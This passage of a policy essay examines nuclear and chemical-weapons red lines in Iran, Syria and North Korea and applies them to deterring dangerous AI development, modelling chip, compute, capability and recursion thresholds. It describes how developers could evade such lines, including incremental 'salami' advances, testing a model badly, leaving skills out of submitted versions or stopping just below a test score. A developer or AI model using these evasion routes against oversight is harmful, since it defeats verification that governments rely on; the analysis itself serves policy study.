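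With twice as many centrifuges, Iran could do the same enrichment in half the time. *Defining Our Red Lines* (Singh, 2012) cited an estimate that Iran was as little as two to four months from having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. *A Redline for Iran* (Brewer and Miller, 2021) put the time at about a month, and in July 2024 the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, put it at one or two weeks. Shortening this time lowers d, because Iran might finish before inspectors noticed and anyone could respond.

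It is hard to say how much the red line held Iran back in 2013. Sanctions were hurting its economy, and American intelligence had judged in 2007 that Iran stopped its work on weapon design in 2003, so its leaders may not have wanted a bomb then. Lebovic (2016) argues in *Red Lines and Green Lights* that Western governments concentrated too much on finding a line. He sees this as part of an old preference for things they can measure over the harder question of what the other side wants.

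A 2015 agreement replaced the line with much tighter limits, which inspectors checked. Donald Trump withdrew from it in 2018, and in 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 60%. By the IAEA's rule of thumb, about 42 kg of that material is enough for one bomb if enriched further. Iran had this much by mid-2022, well past the point Netanyahu marked, and Israel had not bombed its plants.

*Blocking the Breakout* (Noronha, 2024) reports that Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium had reached 142.1 kg by May 2024. Noronha, writing for JINSA, an American advocacy group, urged Washington to work out how it might declare and enforce a red line. Iranian officials hinted at how close they were to a weapon. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton) quotes Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's nuclear agency, who compared the programme to a car and said Iran had made the gearbox and the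 engine, each for its own purpose.

### Deadlines, then bombs

In March 2025 Trump wrote to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and reportedly gave him two months to reach a new deal. Talks began on 12 April. American negotiators first suggested that Iran could keep some low-level enrichment and later demanded that it stop enriching altogether. The threat had a deadline, as Schelling says a compellent threat must, but Iran could not be sure how much compliance would be enough.

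On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations to inspectors. Israel attacked the next day, two days before another round of talks was due. Trump said he had given Iran 60 days and this was day 61. On 22 June American bombers hit three nuclear sites, and a ceasefire followed two days later.

The attack came about three years after Iran had passed the point on Netanyahu's diagram. The biggest change by then was probably a fall in W, Israel's likely losses in the conflict that a strike would bring on. W fell because in 2024 Israel had crippled Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran relied on to retaliate, and damaged Iran's air defences. A government trying to predict when a rival will strike may learn more from the rival's likely losses than from its stated red line.

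Iran's experience also gives other states a reason to doubt assurances. American intelligence officials had said in March that Khamenei had not restarted the weapons programme. Iran was still negotiating, and inspectors were still working in the country, when the bombing began. A state that trusts assurances less as a result will raise q, its estimate of the chance of an attack even if it stays behind the line.

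Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025 but has never let the IAEA inspect it. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, but inspectors had still not returned to any bombed site by November 2026, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

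The IAEA last estimated Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium at 440.9 kg, enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reported that this estimate is for 13 June 2025, the day Israel attacked, and that the agency cannot establish how much there is now or where it is. The strikes set the programme back, but the attackers also lost most of the information they used to get from inspectors. Something similar happened after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, when Saddam Hussein began a larger, secret programme.

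By March 2026 Iran and the United States were at war again. In June American aircraft carried out a second round of new strikes after Trump warned that Tehran would "pay the price" for stalled talks, and Iran fired at Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan (AP, *US launches new strikes on Iran, which fires back at Gulf states and Jordan*, 2026). Days later Trump defended a deal that he said ruled out an Iranian nuclear weapon (CNA, *Iran deal says 'loud and clear' that Tehran won't have a nuclear weapon*, 2026). He also said the bombing could resume if he disliked how Iran carried out the agreement (RFE/RL, *Trump Says US Could Start 'Dropping Bombs' If Iran Doesn't 'Behave'*).

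Washington may have relaxed one of its war aims. *Trump Blows Through His Iran Red Lines in Justifying Peace Deal*, a news story shared on the aggregator Drudge Retort by the user lamplighter (2026), reported that Trump now suggested Iran should have the right to enrich uranium. If that becomes policy, Washington will have bombed Iran twice and then accepted something it refused in 2025.

### Syria crosses in small steps

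On 20 August 2012 a reporter asked Barack Obama whether he might use the military to secure Syria's chemical weapons. According to the White House (2012) transcript, he replied that his red line was "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". He said this would change his calculus and bring "enormous consequences", but he did not say how many weapons would cross the line or what the consequences would be.

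The line covered moving chemical weapons as well as using them, so intelligence agencies had a chance of seeing it crossed before anyone died, and apparently they did. *Syria Chemical Overview*, published by NTI, an American nonprofit that works to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction, describes clear evidence from late 2012 that Syrian units were mixing chemicals and loading them onto special vehicles. The first reported use was in Homs that December.

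Al-Bab's *DENYING THE OBVIOUS*, a timeline on a commentator's website, lists the early incidents. Rebels said the Homs attack killed seven people. Two more alleged attacks in March 2013 reportedly killed about 25. The Syrian government blamed the rebels and asked the UN to investigate. In June the US government concluded that President Assad's forces had used sarin, a nerve agent, several times on a small scale, and promised the rebels military support in response.

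Strategists call this salami tactics, advancing in steps too small for any one to justify the threatened response. Suppose each small attack carries a 5% risk of an American strike. Ten attacks carry a combined risk of about 40%, but the government accepts only 5% at a time, and each unanswered attack makes the next seem safer.

On 21 August 2013 sarin rockets hit Ghouta, a group of suburbs outside Damascus. The American government counted 1,429 dead, though other estimates were lower. Ten days later Obama (2013), in *On The Use of Chemical Weapons by Syrian Government*, called it the worst chemical attack of the century. He said he had decided to strike but would ask Congress first. The British parliament had just voted against taking part. At a later summit in Russia, Obama acknowledged that the American public opposed a strike, according to Time's *Obama Admits Public Opposition To Syria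 Strike (Transcript)*.

Congress never held a final vote. Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead, and Syria joined the treaty that bans them. By mid-2014 it had handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The threat may have achieved more than the planned strike would have, because the strike was limited and would probably have left most of the stock where it was. But Assad did not give up everything. The Congressional Research Service's *Current Issues for Syria's Chemical Weapons and Nuclear Weapons Programs* (2025) states that his government was not complying with the treaty. Sen, in *A Brief History of Chemical Weapons in Syria*, lists repeated violations up to 2018.

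In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. Three days later, Trump ordered a strike on a Syrian airbase with 59 cruise missiles. After another chemical attack, in Douma in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France struck three sites. Each strike carried out a threat, but neither did Assad much harm compared with what he stood to gain from winning the war.

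SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, found no reports of new chemical attacks in 2021. The strikes may have contributed to this, but by then Assad had recovered most of the country and had less reason to use gas. After rebels overthrew him in December 2024, international experts were still unsure what remained of the programme (Rozei 2025, *Fate of Syrian Chemical Weapons Uncertain After Assad's Fall*).

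### North Korea tests a bomb

In May 2003 George W. Bush said that the United States would "not tolerate nuclear weapons in North Korea". By then North Korea had expelled the IAEA's inspectors and announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It was clearly moving towards a weapon, but outsiders could not tell whether it had finished one. In 2005 it said that it had, and it also agreed in principle to dismantle its programme.

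In October 2006 North Korea announced that it would test a nuclear bomb. Christopher Hill, the chief American negotiator, answered that the country could have a future or nuclear weapons, but not both. North Korea carried out the test on 9 October, and seismometers around the world recorded it.

The United States did not attack. Bush warned the same day that he would hold North Korea fully accountable if it passed nuclear weapons or material to anyone else, in effect drawing a new, less strict red line. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions within a week, and four months later the United States and its partners offered North Korea fuel oil in return for closing its main reactor. In 2007 Israel found and bombed a reactor in Syria that North Korea had helped to build. The United States could argue that a reactor was neither a weapon nor nuclear material, and the following year it took North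 Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

Bush's line was fairly clear compared with Obama's, and a nuclear test is among the hardest parts of a weapons programme to hide. But neither Bush nor Hill had said that crossing the line would mean war, and W was very high because North Korean artillery could reach Seoul and much of the American army was in Iraq. The test also came too late to be a useful trigger, since a state that has just tested one bomb may have others ready to fire.

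Ford, writing in the *Fletcher Forum*, describes increasingly severe UN sanctions against North Korea from 2006 to 2017, but finds that governments did almost nothing to discourage other states from leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They would have to do better under the MIRI draft treaty, which also lets members leave.

### Where red lines are weak

Altman and Miller identify four weaknesses in red lines that a state seeking nuclear weapons can exploit. A line can be arbitrary, so that a small step past it hardly looks different from a small step short of it. It can be imprecise or impossible to verify. It can also be incomplete, leaving another route to the same end.

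Obama's red line on Syria, "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", was imprecise. So was Israel's promise not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East. In 1968 its ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, told American officials that a device nobody had tested or announced would not count as introduced. American efforts in the 1970s to stop the spread of plutonium plants were incomplete, and Pakistan got its bomb by enriching uranium instead. Netanyahu's line on Iran's enriched uranium was unusually precise and easy to verify, but it was incomplete because it did not limit the number of centrifuges.

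Fixing one weakness in a red line often creates another. A ban on testing is precise and easy to verify, but a state breaks it only once it has a bomb. A limit on enriched uranium gives earlier warning, but 239 kg is no safer than 241 kg, and a leader may struggle to justify a war over the difference. Altman and Miller also caution that a state that crosses a weak line may not have done so because the line was weak. North Korea might well have tested its bomb whatever Bush had said.

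Altman's data on seizures of territory since 1918 contain only a few cases of a state taking land in small steps in peacetime. It is probably easier to advance a weapons programme this way, because most of the steps happen indoors and many have a civilian use.

### Does backing down make the next threat less believable?

Netanyahu told the UN in 2013 that Iran's president expected to get away with deception partly because North Korea had. He assumed that backing down in one place weakens a state's credibility in another. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether it does.

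*The Credibility of Power* (Press, 2004) studies how German leaders judged British and French threats during the 1930s, when both countries repeatedly gave way to Hitler. The Germans believed the threats when the military balance favoured Britain and France, and dismissed them when it shifted to Germany. Press found that the earlier British and French retreats did not explain these judgements. If he is right, Chinese officials assessing an American AI red line would look at the forces in range and at how much AI matters to Washington, and would give little thought to how it handled its red line in Syria.

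Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo think this approach looks for reputation at the wrong moment. In War on the Rocks' *What American Credibility Myth*, they argue that leaders in a crisis discuss how much their opponent cares, but may already have formed that opinion from the opponent's past behaviour. Reputation should therefore matter most when a state is deciding whether to start a crisis. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister took Britain's conduct over Suez and Rhodesia as evidence that Britain would not fight.

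The test used records of 2,332 military incidents between 1816 and 2001, including threats and displays of force. A country's bad reputation counted fully in the year after it backed down without fighting, then faded to nothing over ten years.

| A country's recent record | Chance that another state challenges it |
| --- | --- |
| Gave way last year | More than twice that of a country that had not given way in ten years |
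| Gave way last year, counting only challengers that were not involved | About 60% higher |
| Gave way last year over territory | More than 15 times higher for a new dispute over territory |
| Fought and won last year | Lower; a country with no such victory in ten years was 50% more likely to face a challenge |

A change of leader made no clear difference. Giving way over other issues had a much smaller, statistically insignificant effect on later territorial disputes. The comparison adjusts for military strength and how often a country gets into disputes, but some countries may both give way and attract challenges because of a weakness it doesn't measure. Building a forbidden weapon is also different from starting a military dispute, so the figures apply only loosely to red lines on technology.

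Tingley and Walter found a similar pattern in a laboratory game: players were more likely to challenge a defender they had seen back down. Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain found that the success of American threats since the Second World War did not depend on whether Washington had carried out earlier ones. In a reply in War on the Rocks, she accepted that a state's record probably influences its adversaries, but denied that a state must intervene in one country to be able to coerce another. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020), a review of newer books, describes growing agreement that reputation matters, with much still unknown about how observers form their judgements.

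Seeing how Washington acted in one similar case could have a fairly large effect on w, the chance that it would strike. Suppose Chinese officials think Washington is equally likely to be resolute, and strike 90% of the time, or reluctant, and strike 30% of the time. They would then put w at 60%. Seeing one retreat should lower their estimate to about 38%, and seeing one strike should raise it to 75%. If they think the earlier case is only half as relevant, their estimate should move half as far, to about 49% or 68%.

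On this reasoning, the attacks on Iran should have made American threats somewhat more believable. But *Dovish Reputation Theory*, a study that draws on historical cases and on surveys of the public and British members of parliament, argues that fighting can also have the opposite effect, because war-weariness can lower a country's resolve and foreigners notice. A Chinese official might conclude from the events of 2026 that the United States is willing to bomb, or that it is too tired of war to do so again soon.

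### From uranium to computing power

Iran's way of staying under a red line would suit an AI developer quite well. A government that respected a limit on training runs could still buy chips, improve its algorithms and wait. With 100,000 chips instead of 10,000, and the same efficiency, the 100-day run in the earlier example would take ten days, so the state that made the threat would have a tenth of the time to notice the run and decide what to do.

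The comparison with AI is weakest on measurement. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and physicists know roughly how much of it makes a bomb. AI progress has no such unit, because better algorithms get more out of the same compute and nobody knows how much is enough for superintelligence. Even with uranium to measure, governments argued for years about where to set Iran's limit, and Israel did not bomb Iran until nearly 13 years after drawing its line.

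China could also do far more damage in return than any of these targets. Syria had little means of hitting back at the United States, and Iran mostly hit American bases and partners in its own region. In 2006 North Korea had only just tested its first bomb, but the danger to Seoul was already a strong reason not to attack. China has hundreds of nuclear warheads and missiles that can reach American cities. In the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, American officials considered attacking its nuclear programme and decided not to.

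The three cases are therefore a better guide to threats against smaller states with large data centres. After June 2025, such a state would have more reason to doubt that holding back or agreeing to talks would keep it safe.

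## Where could a line around AI development be drawn?

Inspectors could weigh uranium, but for AI a government would have to decide what to measure. It could limit the number of chips in one place, the compute used to train a model, what the finished model can do, or an activity such as an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their own successors.

Abecassis of MIRI sets several conditions for deterrence, and three concern the line itself: nobody can reach the forbidden result without crossing it, rivals can monitor it, and governments can state it clearly. Lines that fail these conditions are incomplete, unverifiable or imprecise, which are three of the four weaknesses that Altman and Miller describe. The fourth, which Abecassis's list omits, is arbitrariness, as when a line separates 239 kg of uranium from 241 kg. A war over an arbitrary line is harder to justify, even though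 a crossing is no harder to detect, so the target has reason to lower w.

Weak red lines seem to invite violations. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted a grey area, such as an ambiguous border or an island between two countries. The usual tactic is the fait accompli, which means taking something and betting that the other side won't fight to get it back. Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, compares it to an armed criminal grabbing a rich man's wallet, instead of shooting him for it or threatening him until he hands it over. By Altman's count, states have seized islands 36 times since 1918, and only the seizure of the Falklands led to war.

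An AI builder could make the same bet by finishing a model slightly past the line. Altman adds that a fait accompli works only when the gain is limited, so the builder would want the model to look like an ordinary commercial product. The builder would also have an advantage over Argentina because, unlike an island, a model can't be retaken once its owner has copied it to other sites.

| Line | Could a builder reach superintelligence without crossing it? | Could a rival see a crossing? | Could a government state it exactly? |
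| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips in one place | Perhaps, by linking small sites | Usually, if the site is large | Yes |
| Training compute | Increasingly, as algorithms improve | Only by inference from chips and time | Yes |
| Measured capability | Probably not, if the test is a good one | Only with access to the model | Only for a particular test |
| Intelligence recursion | Only by some other route | Hardly, from outside | Not so far |

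### Counting chips

Abecassis thinks MAIM's lines come too late. He would draw them around advanced chip factories or the concentration of chips in data centres, which would prevent advanced AI development instead of interrupting it. Large data centres are hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling. Scher and colleagues would also look for chips by tracking the supply chain, monitoring electricity use, making surprise inspections and listening to whistleblowers.

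A chip limit is fairly easy to state, although it requires converting different chips into a common unit. The MIRI draft treaty uses the H100, and the parties would probably argue over how many H100s each new chip design counts as.

The limit also has to be low to be useful. Suppose governments wanted a training run of 10²⁶ operations to take at least two years. With chips that do 10¹⁵ operations a second, they would have to cap clusters at about 1,600 chips. A builder could link ten such clusters in different cities, which would cut the time to 73 days if the software could work over the slower connections. Inspectors might then have to look for ten ordinary-looking buildings and the traffic between them.

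A cap this low would also forbid much harmless work. The chips that train models also run them, so the cap would cover companies that only used the chips to answer customers' questions or simulate the weather. A government that bombed a large data centre for exceeding the cap might well find that the centre had only been running customer-service chatbots. The target knows this too, so it would doubt that anyone would go to war over a building whose purpose was unclear.

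### Counting operations

Training compute is a closer measure of the danger than a count of chips, because it reflects how the chips were used. Lawmakers already use it. Under the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶. The last column shows how long the 10,000-chip cluster from the earlier example would need to reach each threshold.

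| Limit (operations) | Source | What happens above it | Time on 10,000 chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²² | MIRI draft treaty | The run needs approval and monitoring | 17 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI draft treaty | The treaty bans the run | 28 hours |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | The developer must notify regulators, assess the risks and report serious incidents | 12 days |
| 10²⁶ | California law | The developer must publish safety information and report critical incidents | 116 days |

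A crude measure is good enough for the two laws because a company that crosses their limits faces paperwork, and a fine if it ignores the paperwork. A developer in Europe can also argue that its model is harmless despite its size. A threat of air strikes needs a much better measure because an appeal can't undo a strike.

The main problem with a compute limit is that better algorithms put it out of date. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold reduction each year. The plausible range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, and the pace may have changed since 2023.

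If the computation needed to train a given model falls threefold a year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations, California's limit, would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later, just above Europe's limit. After a little over four years, it would take 10²⁴, the strictest limit in the MIRI draft. These results depend heavily on Epoch's estimate, which is uncertain. With a halving time of 14 months, the model would still take about 3 × 10²⁵ operations after two years, but with a halving time of five months, it would take only 3.6 × 10²⁴.

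Better algorithms weaken a chip limit in the same way. With them, the 1,600 chips that needed two years for the original run would finish an equivalent run in 81 days.

Governments could lower the limit every year, as Yudkowsky suggests, but they would have to guess how far, because companies would have little reason to report their algorithmic improvements. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on algorithms and verify compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. This might be necessary, but the compute limit would then work only if governments could also police what researchers think about and write down, which is far harder to see from abroad than a data centre.

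A compute limit can also miss what happens after training. California counts later fine-tuning and other changes to the model, and the EU counts most of the computation used to improve a model before its release. Neither counts the computation used to run the finished model. A model can often do better on a hard problem by working longer, or by making many attempts and picking the best. A company could train a model just below the limit and then use far more compute running it.

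This gap is especially bad for a state worried about an intelligence recursion. In Hendrycks and colleagues' illustration, nearly all of the 10,000 copies' thinking would count as running a model. If they found a much more efficient way to train their successor, the whole project might stay under the limit. Barnett and Scher list the implications of this shift towards running models as an open research question.

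### Testing what a model can do

A capability line avoids these problems because it is defined by the dangerous abilities themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues name three that worry them: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. If a test could reliably detect these, the line would work regardless of how many chips the developer had used or how good its algorithms were.

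But a test result depends on much more than the model. Developers usually connect a model to other software, often called scaffolding, that lets it run programs, search for information, keep notes and check its own work. A model may fail a task without these tools and succeed with them. The tester also decides how long the model can work and how many tries it gets. If a model completes a certain cyberattack in 20% of attempts, a tester who allows one attempt would report a 20% success rate, while one who allows ten and counts any success would report about 89%. Both figures would be correct, but a real attacker would probably have more than one attempt.

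The developer is best placed to test a model, because it has the model and knows how to get the best performance from it. However, it would have a motive to test badly if a high score could lead to an air strike. Foreign inspectors would want to test thoroughly, but they might not get the model to perform well even if the developer let them in.

Since nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, a government could cross a capability line without intending to. Abecassis adds that a model can improve considerably after training, through further adjustment or better scaffolding, so one that passed its tests in March might be over the line by June. Because AI systems tend to improve at many things together, a model meant to be a better programmer may turn out to be a better AI researcher too.

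AI researchers disagree about whether capability lines would work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including academics and staff of the leading companies. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were split over red lines for it. A forecasting researcher at a nonprofit said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger.

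A ban on "dangerous autonomous research" describes the danger, but people would disagree about what it covers. A ban on scoring above 80% on a named test is clearer, but it forbids only the score. A developer could evade it by leaving the relevant skill out of the version it submits, or by stopping at 79%. A developer could also be attacked needlessly if its model scored 85% but was useless for real research.

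The interviews are useful mainly for arguments like this one. Most of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited did not take part, so the split may not reflect opinion in the field, and AI has become much better at research since the interviews. But the researchers' expectations about secrecy matter for any line based on capability, because a rival state would have no product to test if a company kept its model for its own use. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear view, half expected companies to do this with models that could do AI research, and only a fifth expected public release.

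### No clear moment in a recursion

Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expects this recursive process to take months, and thinks that other states could notice and disrupt it. Abecassis points out that others think it could go too fast for that. He also objects that a state that waited for this line would be reacting about as late as it could, because the same AIs might be writing ordinary software one week and designing a decisive cyberweapon soon afterwards.

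It's also unclear when a recursion would begin. AI companies already use AI to do AI research, and they use it more each year. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks at research tasks given to the company's agents that would take a person two to four hours. It estimates that the agents completed 46% of these tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March.

The average combines very different results for different kinds of task. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. If monitoring made up four-fifths of a test and writing this code made up the rest, the agents would score 68%. With the proportions reversed, they would score 36%. A government that chose a figure would therefore also have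 to specify the mix of tasks, and a company could change its score by changing what it asked its agents to do.

If the mix were settled, a simple model would give some idea of the figure at which a strike would be justified. If AI does a share f of the work in almost no time and people do the rest at their usual speed, research goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. That is 1.3 times as fast when AI does 23% of the work, nearly 1.9 times at 46%, 10 times at 90% and 20 times at 95%. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about a tenfold speed-up.

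The model overstates how much agents speed up research. Researchers presumably give agents the tasks they expect them to complete, people have to check the results, and experiments have to wait for chips. Tasks of two to four hours are also only part of a research project, so 46% on this measure corresponds to far less than 46% of OpenAI's research. But the shape of the curve is probably about right, with most of the speed-up coming near the end, when small gains in success matter most.

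Suppose, as an illustration and not a forecast, that the odds of success keep growing as they did between March and October. The agents' success rate would reach about 71% by May 2027 and 87% by December 2027, without rising by as much as four percentage points in any month. Salami tactics, which Assad used with small chemical attacks, would therefore suit an AI builder even better. No government would start a war because a company's agents had improved from 46% to 49%, and the next month it would face the same decision about a rise from 49% to 53%.

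Assad presumably advanced in small steps on purpose, but an AI company could do so without a plan, because its products already improve that way. One researcher at a leading company told Field and colleagues that people talk about automated research as something somebody will one day try, but that it seems much more gradual to him. A target government could therefore say honestly that it had never decided to cross a line.

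In the earlier example, a government should strike once it puts π, the chance that the project leads to the feared harm, above 40%. To turn that into a red line, it would have to know which success rate corresponds to π = 40%, and nobody does. One government might say 60% and another 95%. A government that announced 90% would also have to explain to its own citizens why 90% justified a war and 87% did not. OpenAI publishes these figures voluntarily, and a threat tied to them would give it a good reason to stop publishing them.

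Some proposed lines depend on human approval instead of a score. Field and colleagues quote a statement by an international group of scientists who met in Beijing: "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval." This rule is easy to understand, and it marks a real difference in who is in charge. But a company could comply by having an employee approve every request without reviewing it. Approval might become a formality while the company still officially required it, and outsiders would not be able to tell when that happened.

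Access to the projects would help, but Barnett and Scher note that mutual threats of sabotage require AI companies to be both open enough for rival governments to see what they are doing and secure enough to keep out thieves and terrorists. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than the MAIM paper acknowledges.

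### Early lines and late lines

A researcher who until recently worked at one of the leading AI companies told Field and colleagues that a line drawn too early could handicap beneficial work, and one drawn too late would be useless when it was needed. This trade-off also affects the credibility of a threat of force. A large cluster is easy to see and fairly easy to destroy, but it will probably do nothing terrible, so π is low and the builder has good reason to think the threatening state is bluffing. By the time a recursion is under way, π may be high enough to make the threat serious, but the threatening state may not see the recursion, and the results may already exist in several copies.

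Some invented numbers show what this does to p, the builder's estimate of its chance of being stopped.

| Line | d (detection in time) | w (a strike follows) | k (the strike works) | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early: a large cluster of chips | 95% | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Middle: a very large training run | 70% | 50% | 60% | 21% |
| Late: an intelligence recursion | 40% | 80% | 40% | 13% |

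With these numbers the middle line does best because none of its factors is very low. It still wouldn't deter many builders. A p of 21% deters a builder only if they have nearly four times as much to lose as to gain, and someone who expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance will think they have more to gain than to lose.

Inspectors could raise p for the late line to 43% if they raised d from 40% to 90% and caught the recursion early enough to raise k to 60%. That may be why several interviewed researchers who doubted red lines preferred transparency. One wanted mandatory reporting and monitoring so that governments could make informed decisions as AI developed.

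The MAIM paper suggests that the threat of sabotage could persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state can make the threat only if it has a line it can monitor, and it can't monitor the MAIM paper's lines without the inspections it is trying to get. He thinks states would have to threaten something other than clearly dangerous AI projects, and he describes such a threat as unprecedented and close to blackmail.

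A government could solve this problem by drawing a visible line. It could demand inspection of every cluster above a certain size and reserve force for a state that refused. Refusing entry is also a clearer act than going from 46% to 49%. Satellites and electricity records would reveal most of the clusters, and companies could keep using them for harmless work. The line that matters, which comes later in development, would still exist, but inspectors on site would monitor it.

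But refusals can also come in small steps. In the 1990s Iraq let weapons inspectors into most places while delaying them at some sites and arguing over access to Saddam Hussein's palaces. An AI company could admit inspectors to nine buildings and say, perhaps truthfully, that the tenth held a customer's medical records or its own trade secrets. The threatening state would then have to decide whether one locked building was worth a war, and its π for that building might be no higher than it had been for the cluster.

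## Can a threat work if the crossing is noticed late or uncertainly?

To stop an AI project by force, a government has to notice that the project has crossed the red line, decide that the evidence justifies an attack, and carry the attack out. Each step takes time, and all of them have to be finished while a strike can still stop the project, which probably means before the company finishes the model and copies it to other sites.

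Deciding whether to strike may take longest. In Syria, Trump took three days to answer a sarin attack with missiles, and Obama took ten days to decide on a strike he never launched. Both presidents were responding to deaths that everyone could see, in a country that could hardly hit back. Leaders deciding whether to bomb a Chinese data centre because of what its chips seemed to be calculating would probably want more time.

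### Weeks, months or years

In an essay for MIRI, Abecassis raised the possibility that a recursion would be too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja take this to mean days or weeks, and reply that in most projections a recursion takes months to years to reach superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold is less sure, and in AI Frontiers he cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 described a "fast takeoff" lasting minutes, hours or days.

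All of these are guesses about something nobody has seen. AI has taken over much more of the routine work in AI research since Hendrycks and Khoja wrote in September 2025, but that is better evidence of when a recursion might start than of how long it would last.

Some invented numbers show how much the speed and certainty of detection matter. Suppose that spies, satellites and leaks give the threatening state a 20% chance each month of discovering a recursion, and that it then needs one more month to decide and attack. Suppose it is certain to attack, and the attack has a 70% chance of stopping the project.

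| Length of the recursion | Months in which to notice it | d (detection in time) | p (project stopped) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two weeks | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Three months | 2 | 36% | 25% |
| Six months | 5 | 67% | 47% |
| One year | 11 | 91% | 64% |
| Two years | 23 | 99% | 70% |

A builder with as much to gain as to lose holds back only if p is above 50%. On these numbers, the threat fails against a recursion that takes six months but works against one that takes a year. So the threat could fail even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right about "months to years".

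### Making up for a missed crossing

Suppose the target puts d at 60% and k, the chance that a strike works, at 70%. Then p cannot exceed 42%, even if the target is certain that a strike would follow detection. The threat fails if G equals L, and starts to work when L is about 1.4 times G, because 10/(10 + 13.8) is 42%. If G is 10 and the data centre, the chips and the lost work also come to 10, the threatening state has to threaten another 3.8 in losses, for instance by also attacking ports or other data centres. Those extra attacks would be punishment, and they make a wider war more likely.

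An advantage of punishment when detection is slow is that it can come late. With G and L both at 10 and p at 42%, crossing the line still yields an average gain of 1.6. If half of the successful projects are discovered afterwards, the chance that a project succeeds and is then discovered is 29%, so a later penalty of about 5.5 would cancel the gain. But few governments would try to punish a state that had just acquired superintelligence. Late punishment is plausible only if the advantage from AI arrives slowly, as Fearon expects.

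A state that finds out late could also try to copy the technology. Stokes's report for CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. The prospect of theft makes the prize, G, smaller. If G fell from 10 to 5, p* would fall from 50% to 33%, and the threat that failed at 42% would work. A threat to steal is also fairly easy to believe, since governments already steal each other's technology.

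### When the alarm is wrong

A government can also mistakenly conclude that a rival has crossed a red line. In Arnold's example, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, and American analysts conclude that it is surging ahead in the race to superintelligence.

Suppose that 5% of the projects a government watches have crossed its line. Its intelligence services flag 80% of those projects and wrongly flag 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 projects, they would correctly flag 40 of the 50 that have crossed and wrongly flag 95 of the other 950. Only 40 of the 135 flagged projects, or about 30%, would have crossed the line.

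In the earlier example, a strike was justified only if the government put the chance of the feared harm above 40%. One alarm doesn't raise the chance that high, even if every real crossing would lead to the harm. The government could wait for a second alarm from an independent source. Of the 40 projects that had rightly set off the first alarm, 32 would set off the second, compared with 9 or 10 of the 95 innocent ones. When both alarms go off, the crossing is therefore real 77% of the time, which is enough to justify a strike. But waiting for the second alarm delays the strike, and requiring both means the government catches only 64% of real crossings.

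Mistaken strikes also weaken the threat directly, because they raise q, the chance that a state is hit even if it stays behind the line. The threat then deters only when p is above (G + qL)/(G + L), or 2p − q > 1 if G and L are equal. Here are the results for the two ways of responding to alarms, if a strike destroys its target 70% of the time.

| The government strikes after | Alarms that are right | p | q | 2p − q |
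| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One alarm | 30% | 56% | 7% | 1.05 |
| Two independent alarms | 77% | 45% | 0.7% | 0.89 |

Striking after one alarm would be barely enough to deter builders, but most strikes would hit projects that had not crossed the line, and the government would lose more than it gained from them. It therefore has good reason to wait for a second alarm, which gives a builder who knows this good reason to cross.

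False alarms would also accumulate, because a red line might have to last for years. If the government assessed each project once a month with a 10% error rate, a project that never crossed the line would have a 72% chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

Alarms also become less reliable when the threat works. If it works so well that only 1% of projects cross the red line, only about 7% of single alarms are right. Analysts would then get used to false alarms, and a builder might count on analysts to dismiss a real one.

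### Attacking on suspicion

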